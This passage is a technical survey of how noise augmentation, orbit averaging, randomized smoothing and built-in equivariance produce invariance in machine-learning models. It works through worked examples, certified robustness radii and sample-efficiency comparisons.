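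Adding this noise doesn't change the value of f, so it is an exact symmetry of f, even though it is additive, random and possibly Gaussian. A model can therefore fit the labels while giving the same prediction for every noisy copy of an input. Akbar and colleagues study data in which a hidden common cause affects both the input and the label, so that an ordinary fit learns a misleading link between the two. When the noise leaves the true function's output unchanged, adding it is equivalent to intervening on the process that produced the inputs. This can reduce the bias, provided the noise acts along the misleading features.

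Using noise to make a function invariant requires knowing beforehand which directions are irrelevant, just as augmenting with rotations requires knowing that a rotated shoe is still a shoe. Ordinary Gaussian noise requires no such knowledge, but it also penalises the function's slope in the directions that matter.

### Graded damping and all-or-nothing averaging

Gaussian averaging replaces f(x) with its mean over noisy copies of x, which multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). If σω = 1, the wave keeps 61% of its amplitude after one averaging, 37% after two, and 0.7% after ten. Because the variances of independent noise add, averaging twice at noise level σ is the same as averaging once at σ√2. Orbit averaging has only the eigenvalues 1 and 0, so it either keeps a component whole or deletes it, and repeating it has no further effect.

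Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) compare the two kinds of operator in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. They average a function over permutations of the input's coordinates. If the permutations form a group and all have equal weight, the operator is a projection, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. They also consider sets that are not groups, such as shifts of a picture by a few pixels, and weights that favour small changes. In general, the operator is then not a projection. It weakens some components of the function more than others, and they call it a smoothing operator. The functions it produces are stable under small shifts but not invariant to them.

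Rotations can also smooth a function if the sampling covers only part of the group. For functions of the angle θ around a circle, averaging over rotations of up to 15 degrees either way leaves the slow wave cos θ with 99% of its height and the faster wave cos 4θ with 83%. Rotating training pictures by a few degrees likewise damps faster variation more than slow variation, even though the full set of rotations is a group.

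Gaussian averaging also never multiplies a wave by exactly zero, so in principle one could undo the blur, and two different functions never end up the same. Orbit averaging does merge different functions, which is why it can shrink the divergence in the bounds of Lyle and colleagues. Other noise distributions damp waves at different rates. *Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* also studies Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. In the simplest form, averaging over Laplace noise multiplies a wave by 1/(1 + σ²ω²/2). At σω = 5, that leaves 7% of the wave, compared with about four millionths under Gaussian noise.

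### Noise on a circle

On a circle the two kinds of averaging can meet. Keep a point's distance from the origin fixed, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its angle. A wave cos kθ then keeps a share exp(−k²σ²/2) of its height:

| Angle noise (radians) | Share of cos θ kept | Share of cos 4θ kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
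| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Uniformly random rotation | 0 | 0 |

Noise of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) blurs the function. At 3 radians the noise wraps around the circle, so all angles are nearly equally likely and the average is almost the same as the average over uniformly random rotations. Any dependence on distance from the origin survives at every noise level, because changing the angle doesn't change the distance.

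*Local Group Invariant Representations via Orbit Embeddings* (Raj, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a general scheme based on a probability distribution over the group. There is no invariance if the distribution puts all its weight on the transformation that changes nothing, and complete invariance if it is uniform. A distribution that peaks at "no change" and falls off gradually gives partial invariance, making extreme transformations rare without forbidding them. Earlier work, such as *Learning with Group Invariant Features* (2015), obtained local invariance by sampling from a subset of the group, with a sharp cut-off.

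The scheme also covers translations, but widening the noise cannot lead to a uniform distribution over all of them, because that would have to give the same probability to infinitely many regions of equal size. Raj and colleagues therefore note that a group like this needs a non-uniform distribution, and Gaussian noise is one choice. As σ grows, it damps every wave towards zero, so only constant functions survive unchanged. Widening the noise on the circle also leads to full invariance, but there the result can still depend on the distance from the origin.

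### Insensitivity as a local invariance

Few people who say that noise teaches invariance mean invariance to every translation. They usually mean that the output should barely change when the input changes a little. van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, defend this weaker notion and make it precise. What they call strict invariance is the exact kind. Insensitivity means that for a randomly drawn transformation t,

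probability that [f(x) − f(t(x))]² exceeds L is less than ε,

for every x, where L is a tolerance and ε a small probability.

For example, take a linear function whose weight vector has length 1, and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to its input. The change in output is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, so it exceeds 0.2 in size about 4.6% of the time. The function is therefore insensitive to this noise with L = 0.2² = 0.04 and ε = 0.05, but it is strictly invariant only to shifts perpendicular to its weight vector.

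They use handwritten digits to argue for tolerance. Recognising a 6 at a slight tilt is useful, but full rotation invariance would make a 6 and a 9 indistinguishable. A function can't be strictly invariant to slight tilts alone, because strict invariance to some transformations implies strict invariance to all their combinations. If rotating by one degree never changes the output, then neither do 180 such rotations, which turn a 6 into a 9. Similarly, if no shift of length 0.1 ever changes the output, then neither do 100 such shifts in a row, which can turn the shoe into a T-shirt at a distance of 10. With a tolerance, the changes can add up. If each shift changes the score by 0.01, 100 shifts can change it by 1, which is enough to go from "shoe" to "T-shirt".

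Van der Wilk and colleagues build a model by summing an ordinary function over a set of altered versions of the input. If the set is the input's orbit, the model is strictly invariant. With any other set, two inputs get similar outputs to the extent that their sets overlap. Two orbits either coincide or have no point in common, whereas the overlap between two clouds of Gaussian noise shrinks gradually as the inputs move apart. At σ = 0.5, the clouds around two pictures a distance of 0.1 apart share 92% of their probability, and those around pictures 10 apart share practically none.

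They also learn from the data how large the alterations should be. The ordinary training loss is a poor guide, because a flexible model can fit the training set well with or without the invariance. In one of their examples, the true function stays the same when its two inputs swap places. The model without this symmetry fits the training data slightly better but predicts new points much worse. They choose instead by the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels when averaged over possible functions, weighted by their prior probability. It measures how well earlier parts of the training set predict later ones, and in this example it is higher for the symmetric model. They do this for Gaussian processes, a class of models in which the marginal likelihood is comparatively easy to estimate. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable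 Laplace Approximations* (2022) extends the approach to deep networks with an approximation that contains a term favouring invariant models.

Under this definition, noise augmentation does teach a kind of invariance. But the definition is easy to satisfy for noise, because every continuous function is insensitive to weak enough noise around any given input. "Insensitive to noise of this size" is therefore another way of saying "smooth at this scale". Insensitivity to tilts is more specific, because it restricts the function in only a few of the 784 directions and allows it to be steep in the others.

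Bouyahia and colleagues propose a measure for any augmentation, the group diameter, which is the largest distance an alteration can move an input. A small diameter keeps the copies close to the original data but regularises little. A large one makes the trained model depend less on its particular training set, but increases bias and sensitivity to the choice of alterations. The measure suits small rotations and shifts, which they test on images of digits and clothing. It suits Gaussian noise less well, because the noise has no largest displacement. It also works less well for turning pictures upside down, which moves them a long way but adds no bias if upside-down pictures are as common in the data as upright ones.

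### What each average guarantees

Averaging over noise when a model is in use can guarantee something about its behavior on a new input, which training on noisy copies does not do by itself. The guarantee concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make the model fail and that are often too small for a person to see. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take any classifier, run it on many noisy copies of the input and return the most frequent answer.

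Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier answers "shoe" on a share p of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority answer is still "shoe" for every input within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the standard normal quantile, the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. With more than two classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between the quantiles for the most frequent class and the runner-up.

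The worst case in the proof is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move. Of all classifiers that answer "shoe" on 90% of the copies, it loses the most "shoe" answers when the attacker moves the input by a distance d. The input starts 1.28σ inside the boundary, so after the move the share of "shoe" answers is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. With σ = 0.5, the share is 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to one half at d = 0.64. The result is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from σ and p alone.

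The radius grows slowly as the classifier becomes more certain. At σ = 0.5, it is 1.16 when the share p is 99% and 1.55 when p is 99.9%. It becomes infinite only when p = 1, which, as Cohen and colleagues point out, requires a classifier that gives the same answer almost everywhere. This is the limiting case of the earlier argument that a function invariant to all shifts must be constant.

Rounding the smoothed score to a class label does make the output exactly constant within a small radius, even though the score itself changes gradually. That region does not move with the input. After a move of 0.3, only 0.34 of the original radius of 0.64 is still guaranteed.

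For 784 pixels, noisy copies at σ = 0.5 lie about 14 from the original, so the noise is far larger than any change it protects against. It also costs accuracy. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee out to the given radius:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
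|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel from black to white, or change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. The method estimates p from samples and accepts a small chance of error.

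Averaging over the four rotations of the shoe covers the whole orbit, even if the upside-down picture is at distance 10 from the upright one, far beyond any radius in the table. But the average gives no guarantee for an upright shoe with one altered pixel, because that picture has a different orbit.

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) combines the two guarantees for models that are exactly invariant to permutations, rotations, reflections or translations of their input, such as a set of points in space. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so rotating a noisy copy gives the same distribution as adding noise to a rotated copy, and the smoothed model remains invariant. A radius of 0.64 around one input then holds around every point of its orbit. The paper proves that this guarantee is the best possible from the same information for translations of the whole set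 of points, and it derives stronger guarantees for rotations.

### When noise training helps the smoothed classifier

In practice, smoothing an ordinary classifier works badly, so engineers first train it on noisy copies of its training data. Cohen and colleagues justify this with an inequality, which *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) recounts. By the same convexity argument that Lyle and colleagues use for orbit averaging, training on noisy copies lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged output. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) adds that noise training reduces the set of functions that can fit the training data. The smoothed classifier loses flexibility, but its accuracy on new data comes closer to its accuracy on the training set.

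Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, ask whether noise training always helps. They consider two classes and assume that the learner finds the best possible classifier for whatever data it sees. They then compare the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs with and without noise in training. The answer depends on the interference distance, their term for the distance between separate regions of the input space that belong to the same class.

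If the regions are far apart, noise training can only do harm. Averaging shrinks an isolated region because points near its edge have more of the other class around them. Noise in training shrinks it once, and smoothing shrinks it again. If the regions are close together, noise in training can instead fill the gap between them.

In a version of their one-dimensional example with simple numbers, the true class is 1 between 0 and 2 and between 3 and 5, and 0 everywhere else. Test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the smoothing noise is uniform over a window of width 9.

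- Without noise in training, the classifier learns the true regions. A window of width 9 contains at most 4 units of class 1, which is a minority, so the smoothed classifier always answers 0. It is wrong on 80% of the inputs.
- With training noise uniform over a window of width 2.5, class 1 is in the majority throughout the gap, so the classifier learns a single region from 0 to 5. The smoothed classifier then answers 1 for all the test inputs and is wrong only in the gap, on 20% of them.
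- If the gap is 2 units wide instead of 1, the same training noise no longer fills it. The smoothed classifier answers 0 everywhere again, and the noise in training has gained nothing.

Pal and Sulam found the same pattern in simulations with discs of radius 10 scattered over a 100-by-100 square. When the discs had to be at least 3 units apart, training with noise never helped. With smaller gaps, it helped once the smoothing was strong enough. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained networks at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each one at many levels. Some noise in training was always better than none. The best training level often differed from the smoothing level, although practitioners usually set the two equal.

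Pal and Sulam take the image results as a sign that real classes consist of closely packed regions, but there is a simpler explanation. Their theory assumes that the classifier is correct everywhere, including far from the data, whereas a network trained only on clean pictures may give close to arbitrary answers on pictures 14 units away. Training on noisy copies fixes that whether or not the regions are close together. Pal and Sulam themselves compare smoothing an ordinary classifier to testing it on a kind of data it was not trained on. They do not yet have an efficient way to measure the interference distance of a real data set, which would help to separate the two explanations.

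## Whether training on transformed copies gives exact invariance

Training on all four rotations of each picture makes a linear model exactly invariant, but it constrains a more flexible model only on the training pictures and their rotated copies. How close a model comes to exact invariance depends on the kind of model and on how many transformations the training uses.

### How many transformations exact invariance takes

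Tahmasebi and colleagues study a learner simple enough to analyse completely. It fits functions from a class of dimension r, which consists of the weighted sums of r basis functions. Transforming the inputs of a function in this class gives another function in the class. The invariant functions form a smaller class of dimension r_inv. The learner is a projection estimator, whose basis functions are uncorrelated over the inputs and scaled to a mean square of 1. It sets the weight on each basis function to the average, over the training examples, of the label times that function.

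Because these weights are plain averages over the data, training on copies made with a set S of transformations gives the same function as fitting the original data and then averaging the fitted function over S. This guarantees exact invariance only if averaging any function in the class over S gives the same result as averaging it over the whole group.

A subset of the group rarely meets that condition. Suppose the class contains a function that is 1 on the upright shoe and 0 on its other three rotations. Averaging it over three of the four rotations gives 1/3 on three of the pictures and 0 on the fourth. Only averaging over all four gives the same value, 1/4, on every picture. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove more generally that, for finite groups, exact invariance requires the whole group if the class can represent every pattern of variation that the group allows along an orbit.

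If the function class is less expressive, averaging over fewer rotations can be enough for exact invariance. The shoe's scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 vary around their mean as 0.2 cos θ, where θ is the rotation angle, so averaging over rotations by 0 and 180 degrees makes every score 0.7. The same averaging leaves scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 unchanged because they vary as cos 2θ.

Polynomial models can be made exactly invariant to an infinite group by training on copies of the data transformed by finitely many of its members. In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) fit polynomials to the positions of particles by least squares, using rotated copies of the data. For particles on a circle and polynomials of degree K, K + 1 equally spaced rotations make the fit exactly invariant and identical to that of a model restricted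 to invariant polynomials from the start. Rotations in three dimensions require specially constructed sets, whose size grows at least as fast as the cube of the degree. The published sets have 11 rotations for degree 2, 300 for degree 9 and 207,576 for degree 51.

In their simulations, the departure from symmetry barely changed as these sets grew, then vanished once the set was large enough for the degree of the polynomial. With random rotations, the departure instead shrank steadily, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rotations, so reducing it tenfold took a hundred times as many.

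### How many transformations a low error takes

A low error on new inputs takes far fewer transformations than exact invariance. For n training examples and a random sample S of the group, Tahmasebi and colleagues show that the expected squared error, measured from the best invariant function in the class, is at most a constant times

r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

The first term is the error from estimating the invariant part, and full augmentation has this error too. The second is the noise left in the directions that full augmentation would remove, and averaging over a random sample shrinks it by a factor of |S|. For a group of any size, once |S| reaches r/r_inv, the second term is no larger than the first, so more copies can reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

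Suppose a function takes 20 numbers whose order does not matter, and the class is all polynomials of degree 2 or less. The class has 231 dimensions: 1 constant, 20 linear terms, 20 squares and 190 products of pairs. The polynomials that reordering leaves unchanged span only four dimensions: the constant, the sum, the sum of squares and the sum of products of pairs. The threshold is therefore 231/4, or about 58 random orderings out of 2.4 × 10¹⁸. With 1,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, the error is 0.231 without augmentation, 0.008 with 58 orderings, 0.0044 with 580 and 0.004 with every ordering.

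At 58 orderings the fitted function is still visibly not invariant, since random averaging has only shrunk its non-invariant part to about 13% of its original size (one over the square root of 58). Stronger requirements take more orderings:

| Requirement | Orderings needed |
|---|---|
| Same error as full augmentation, up to a constant factor | about 58 |
| The same, with one sample that works for every target function | about 314 |
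| Exact invariance for quadratic functions, with unequal weights allowed | at most 29,262 |
| Exact invariance for a class with every pattern of variation | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The first two rows ignore constant factors. The second has an extra factor of log r because one sample is drawn and reused. The third comes from a general bound. The non-invariant quadratic functions break up into blocks of two kinds, of sizes 19 and 170, that reordering never mixes, so the bound is 19² + 170² + 1 = 29,262.

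These results treat augmentation as a preprocessing step in front of a fixed learner. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that someone free to change the learner can impose the symmetry directly, without summing over the group. The theory does not cover neural networks, because the network trained on two data sets together is not the average of the networks trained on each. Small samples of transformations still seem to work well in practice. Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025) report strong results with ten sampled transformations per example in *LieAugmenter*, whose method learns which transformations to apply while it trains the network.

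### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A single trained network is seldom exactly invariant, but an average of many can be. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel showed in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) that full augmentation makes an infinitely large ensemble exactly equivariant, although its members are not.

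The average over all possible ensemble members is exactly invariant because each member has an equally likely partner with the upright and upside-down scores swapped. Turning the shoe upside down rearranges its pixels. If the weights that multiply the pixels are rearranged in the same way, the network gives the upside-down shoe the score that the original network gave the upright one. Both sets of starting weights are equally likely because the usual random start draws the weights independently from the same distribution. With full augmentation, both also have the same loss, so gradient descent keeps them matched throughout training. If one trained network scores the upright shoe 0.9 and the upside-down shoe 0.5, its partner scores them 0.5 and 0.9, and the pair averages 0.7 on both. This holds for any input, not only the training images, and at any stage of training.

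A finite ensemble has only a random selection of partners, and each member needs a full training run. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* replaces the ensemble with a Bayesian network, which needs only one. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each, and it predicts by averaging over weights drawn from that distribution. The paper proves that if the distribution starts out symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, and the average prediction stays exactly equivariant throughout training, though predictions from single draws may not be equivariant. The proof assumes that rearranging the weights turns any distribution the network can learn into another such distribution, which is true of the usual independent Gaussians when the group permutes the weights. It also assumes that the prior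 (the distribution assumed before seeing data) is symmetric, though the effect of an asymmetric prior fades as the data grow.

Exact invariance still requires infinitely many draws. With T draws, the gap shrinks like one over the square root of T, and the experiments confirm that rate. In tests on Fashion-MNIST with all four rotations, invariance was measured by the mean squared difference between predictions for a rotated image and the original. Increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered this difference from 0.057 to 0.033 with a symmetric prior, and from 0.088 to 0.035 with a random one.

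In a second test with 5,000 images, 92.7% of an ordinary Bayesian network's predictions matched the most common prediction across rotated copies of the same image. The best alternative trained a network a quarter as wide and then built the full network from rotated copies of its filters. With plain gradient descent, this raised agreement to 96.8% and accuracy from 79.0% to 80.0%. With AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, making the distribution symmetric early in training made the result less equivariant.

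### When augmentation covers only part of the group

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, varied how much of the rotation group the augmentation covers. The networks learn to predict the next state of a small simulated world from its current state and an action. The laws of this world are the same in every orientation, so a perfect predictor would be equivariant. Wang trained an ordinary network on copies rotated by up to some maximum angle, in two and in three dimensions, and compared it with a network that had the symmetry built in and saw no rotated copies. The table gives the error in unfamiliar orientations divided by the error in familiar ones, over five runs per setting:

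| Training | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67 | 951 |
| Narrowest range of rotations | 118.9 | 37.6 |
| All rotations | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Built-in symmetry, no augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on all rotations nearly closes the gap in error with built-in symmetry, but it does not make the model exactly equivariant. Wang also measured the largest mismatch between rotating the input and rotating the output, as a share of the output's size. This was 7.8% in two dimensions and 5.1% in three after training on all rotations, and about 10⁻⁷, the computer's rounding error, with built-in symmetry.

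Larger networks and more data did not make up for missing rotations. Wang fixed the augmentation at half a turn in two dimensions and at rotations of up to 90 degrees in three, then made the network up to 313 times as large as the symmetric one and raised the number of training scenes from 256 to 4,096. In two dimensions the error ratio rose from 29.8 to 48.9, partly because the error fell faster on covered rotations than on the others. In three dimensions the ratio stayed between 41 and 106. The mismatch never fell below 34%. When the augmentation covered every rotation, more data eventually brought the ordinary network's error below the symmetric network's, but its mismatch stayed more than 100,000 times as large as the symmetric network's.

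The leftover mismatch slightly reduced accuracy in unfamiliar orientations when a planner used the networks to turn objects to a target orientation. Over 288 tasks, the ratio of final error in unfamiliar orientations to final error in familiar ones was 1.40 without augmentation, 1.07 with it (95% interval 1.01 to 1.12) and 1.00 with built-in symmetry.

Wang ran everything on a laptop, and the simulated worlds are mostly made from the same mathematical building blocks as the symmetric network, which he acknowledges favors that network. Symmetry made the network's error equal in every orientation, but the error was still moderate. A companion paper, *Certified World Models* (2026), found the same near-equality for augmented networks over ten prediction steps, with ratios of 0.93 to 1.02, compared with 1.84 to 2.75 without augmentation.

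Wang also tried two ways to get exact symmetry from an ordinary network at prediction time. Averaging over the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself left a mismatch of 1.2% and made predictions 85 times slower. Such an average is exact only for those 60 rotations. Rotating each input to a standard orientation first, set by the directions in which its points spread most, was as exact as built-in symmetry and added almost no computation. This method fails for shapes that spread equally in two directions, because they have no unique standard orientation.

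Training data can already contain the rotations that augmentation would add. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained convolutional networks on simulated channel flow. The networks became closer to equivariant as the training set grew, whether or not the training used rotated copies. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall, which fits the physics because eddies far from a wall have less of a preferred direction.

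### How transformers represent symmetries

Wang's ordinary networks failed on rotations outside the range they trained on, but some architectures do better. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (two blocks, with one attention head each) to classify shapes given as sets of points. They varied the group and the number of transformed copies per shape, and measured test accuracy and how much the predicted class probabilities changed when a shape was transformed.

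The transformer learned to ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of scale, which all preserve angles, from a few transformed copies each. Combinations, such as rotation with shifting, needed more copies on ModelNet10, the set of household objects. Stretching and shearing, which distort angles, needed many more still, and accuracy stayed lower even then. One of the two data sets contained shapes that differ only in properties such as the number of holes, which stretching does not change, so wrong labels do not explain the lower accuracy there.

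In a second experiment, the models were trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The transformer stayed largely invariant beyond its training range. DeepSets, an older network that processes every point separately before pooling the results, did little better than random guessing on larger shifts.

A transformer's attention weights can stay the same when a shape is rotated. The transformer computes the weight that point i gives to point j from a score of the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.6, and turning both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which also have an inner product of 0.6. B need not be a multiple of the identity, because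 the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same row. The researchers looked for this pattern in a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies per shape, and its attention weights on new shapes barely changed under rotation.

An ordinary fully connected network has to learn the inner product from examples, whereas a transformer computes one at every layer. This probably explains much of the difference from Wang's result, although the tasks differ too. Small changes in a classifier's scores can leave its predicted class the same, but changes that small would count as errors in predicting an object's exact position.

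### Building the symmetry in, or learning it at scale

In *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) give the usual case for building the symmetry into the architecture. Doing so narrows the search during training, which can speed up learning and reduce the data needed. It also lets the network share weights, so that one edge detector works for every orientation, while an augmented network must learn a separate detector for each. They grant that augmentation is easier to program and also covers changes such as cropping and elastic distortion, which do not fit neatly into the symmetry groups that these architectures use.

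The main argument against built-in symmetry is speed. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry can run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because their code is less optimised, and they can be harder to train. AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped AlphaFold2's built-in symmetry in favour of augmentation, and several other scientific models have since done the same.

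Brehmer and colleagues tested whether the advantage of built-in symmetry lasts at scale in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), using a benchmark of interacting rigid bodies. According to Wang's summary, the symmetric networks made better use of limited data, and augmentation closed that gap given enough passes over the data. The symmetric networks still performed better at every compute budget tested. Such comparisons depend on how compute is measured, because a network that needs fewer arithmetic operations can still take more processor time if those operations are slow.

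Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, ask how much an ordinary network loses by having to learn the symmetry. They split the loss in the same way as the augmented loss, after rotating each output back to match the original input. The variance across rotations, divided by the total loss, is the share due to imperfect equivariance, and averaging the outputs over all rotations would save exactly that share. They measured it on held-out molecules for three models:

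| Model and task | Weights | Training examples | Share of loss from imperfect equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP, forces on atoms | 1 to 6 million | 500 to 950,000 | 0.1% within 10,000 steps, later 0.3% |
| Proteína, generating protein backbones | 60 to 400 million | 200 to 225,000 | 0.04% to 6% after 1 million steps |
| VoxMol, reconstructing molecules | 7 to 111 million | 11,000 to 1.1 million | 2% within 10,000 steps, 5% to 10% at 50,000 |

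In each case the share fell steeply within the first 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, at nearly the same step regardless of model or data set size. With 950,000 molecules, EScAIP's share had fallen this far a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data. Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Early in training, the variance part is 10 to 1,000 times better conditioned than the rest, so its curvature varies less between directions and gradient descent is more efficient. The share can rise again later because the main error keeps falling while the variance levels off. When EScAIP was trained on 5,000 molecules or fewer, the variance itself kept growing.

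They conclude that ordinary networks may reach a lower error than symmetric ones in the same computing time, unless symmetric ones become faster. For predicting a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, they consider built-in symmetry uncontroversial, because distances and angles are already invariant and take little computation.

Three things weaken the argument for leaving the symmetry out. EScAIP is a favourable case, because all its internal features are rotation-invariant by design and only the last layer can break the symmetry. The share of the squared loss measures what output averaging would save, which can be less than what symmetric training would save, as it was in the linear regression analysed by Lawrence and colleagues. Finally, squaring makes the mismatch look small. A share of 0.3% means the variation across rotations is about 5% as large as the typical error, and a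 share of 6% means about 24%.

VoxMol is nearly equivariant only in its output. Shen and colleagues compared its internal representation of a rotated molecule with the rotated representation of the original. The similarity was 0.6, where 1 means the same direction, about as high as between two different molecules. Averaging its outputs would not change these representations. Adly makes the related point that averaging outputs in training and in use reproduces an invariant network only if the symmetry constrains only the output, and many symmetric architectures constrain every layer.

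Whether a small mismatch matters depends on the use. In physics, angular momentum is conserved because of rotation symmetry. Klintebäck and colleagues simulated three particles on a circle for 10 million time steps, with an energy function that was symmetric except for a small added term, and angular momentum quickly stopped being conserved. They explain that in most systems such an error grows exponentially with time, so a model for long molecular simulations needs to be symmetric to very high precision. A small mismatch matters less when finding the stable shape of a molecule, because the error in the final positions is proportional to the error in the predicted forces, whether or not the model respects the symmetry.

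## How many training examples each is worth

A network can need much less training data even if it is only nearly invariant. One way to measure the saving is to find the number N of ordinary examples that gives the same error as training on n augmented examples. The augmentation is then worth N − n extra examples.

### A linear model with 50 weights

This example uses a linear model with 50 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and training inputs spread evenly over all directions. The label noise has variance 1. The true weights have a squared length of 1 and lie in the 10-dimensional space of weights that a symmetry group leaves unchanged. The error below is the expected squared difference between the learned function and the true one.

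Ordinary regression estimates each of the 50 weights with a variance of 1/n, so its error is V = 50/n. Noise augmentation multiplies every weight by s = 1/(1 + σ²), which reduces the variance to s²V but adds a squared bias of (1 − s)². The total error is smallest at σ² = V, where it equals V/(1 + V). Full augmentation with the group leaves 10 of the 50 directions to estimate, so the error is 10/n.

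| Examples | No augmentation | Best noise level | Full group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |

The noise formula V/(1 + V) equals 50/(n + 50), which is the error of ordinary regression with 50 more examples, so the best noise level is worth 50 examples whether the training set has 100 or 1,000. The group's error of 10/n equals 50/(5n), so using the group has the same effect as having five times as many examples. That is worth 400 extra examples at n = 100 and 4,000 at n = 1,000. As n grows, the relative gain from noise shrinks, while a correct symmetry of this size still cuts the error to a fifth.

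In general, the number of training examples that noise augmentation is worth equals the number of weights times the label noise variance, divided by the squared length of the true weights. If the label noise had a variance of 4, the augmentation would be worth 200 examples. The added noise also has to shrink as the data grow. An added noise variance of 0.5 is best at n = 100, but at n = 1,000 it gives an error of 0.13, compared with 0.05 without added noise.

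### Random features

Real training inputs are never spread perfectly evenly. Elesedy and Zaidi give an exact formula for Gaussian inputs. They compare ordinary least squares with the orbit average of the same fitted model, when the true function is invariant. Let d be the number of weights and A the space of weight directions that orbit averaging removes. When n is greater than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected test error by

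label noise variance × dim A / (n − d − 1).

With d = 50 and dim A = 40, the gain from a random sample is 0.82 at n = 100, about twice the 0.40 of the evenly spread design. At n = 1,000 the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.042 and 0.040. The random sample's gain is larger because a small random sample covers some directions poorly, and least squares makes large errors along them. This gain becomes infinite when n is within one of d.

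With fewer examples than d − 1, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the formula describes the smallest of them. If the features have variance 1 and w is the vector of true weights, the gain is

dim A × [ |w|² n(d − n) / (d(d − 1)(d + 2)) + label noise variance × n / (d(d − n − 1)) ].

At n = 25 the two parts are 0.20 and 0.83. The first part would remain even with perfect labels, because the smallest exact fit puts some of the signal into directions that the symmetry rules out. A model with only the 10 invariant weights would recover the true function exactly from 25 perfect labels.

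The formula does not depend on the size of the group. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to reorder 50 features, and averaging over all of them removes 49 dimensions, because the only linear functions that ignore the order are multiples of the sum. Averaging over just the 50 cyclic shifts removes the same 49. A group with two members removes one dimension if it flips the sign of one feature, and all 50 if it flips every sign. At n = 100, the gain is 1.00 from ignoring the order and 0.02 from ignoring the sign of one feature.

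The same formula holds for equivariant models, with dim A replaced by the number of weights minus the number that equivariance leaves free. For example, a linear map from 50 features to 50 outputs has 2,500 weights. If reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way, only two free weights remain. Each output is then the matching feature times one weight, plus the sum of all features times the other.

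Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, extends the result to kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on the features that a kernel defines. The result is a lower limit on the gain instead of an exact value:

gain ≥ (label noise variance × D + E) / (√n M + ρ/√n)².

Here M is the largest similarity the kernel gives between an input and itself, ρ is the ridge penalty, and E is a nonnegative approximation error. D is an effective dimension for the non-invariant part, equal to the squared difference between the original kernel and the orbit-averaged one, averaged over all pairs of inputs.

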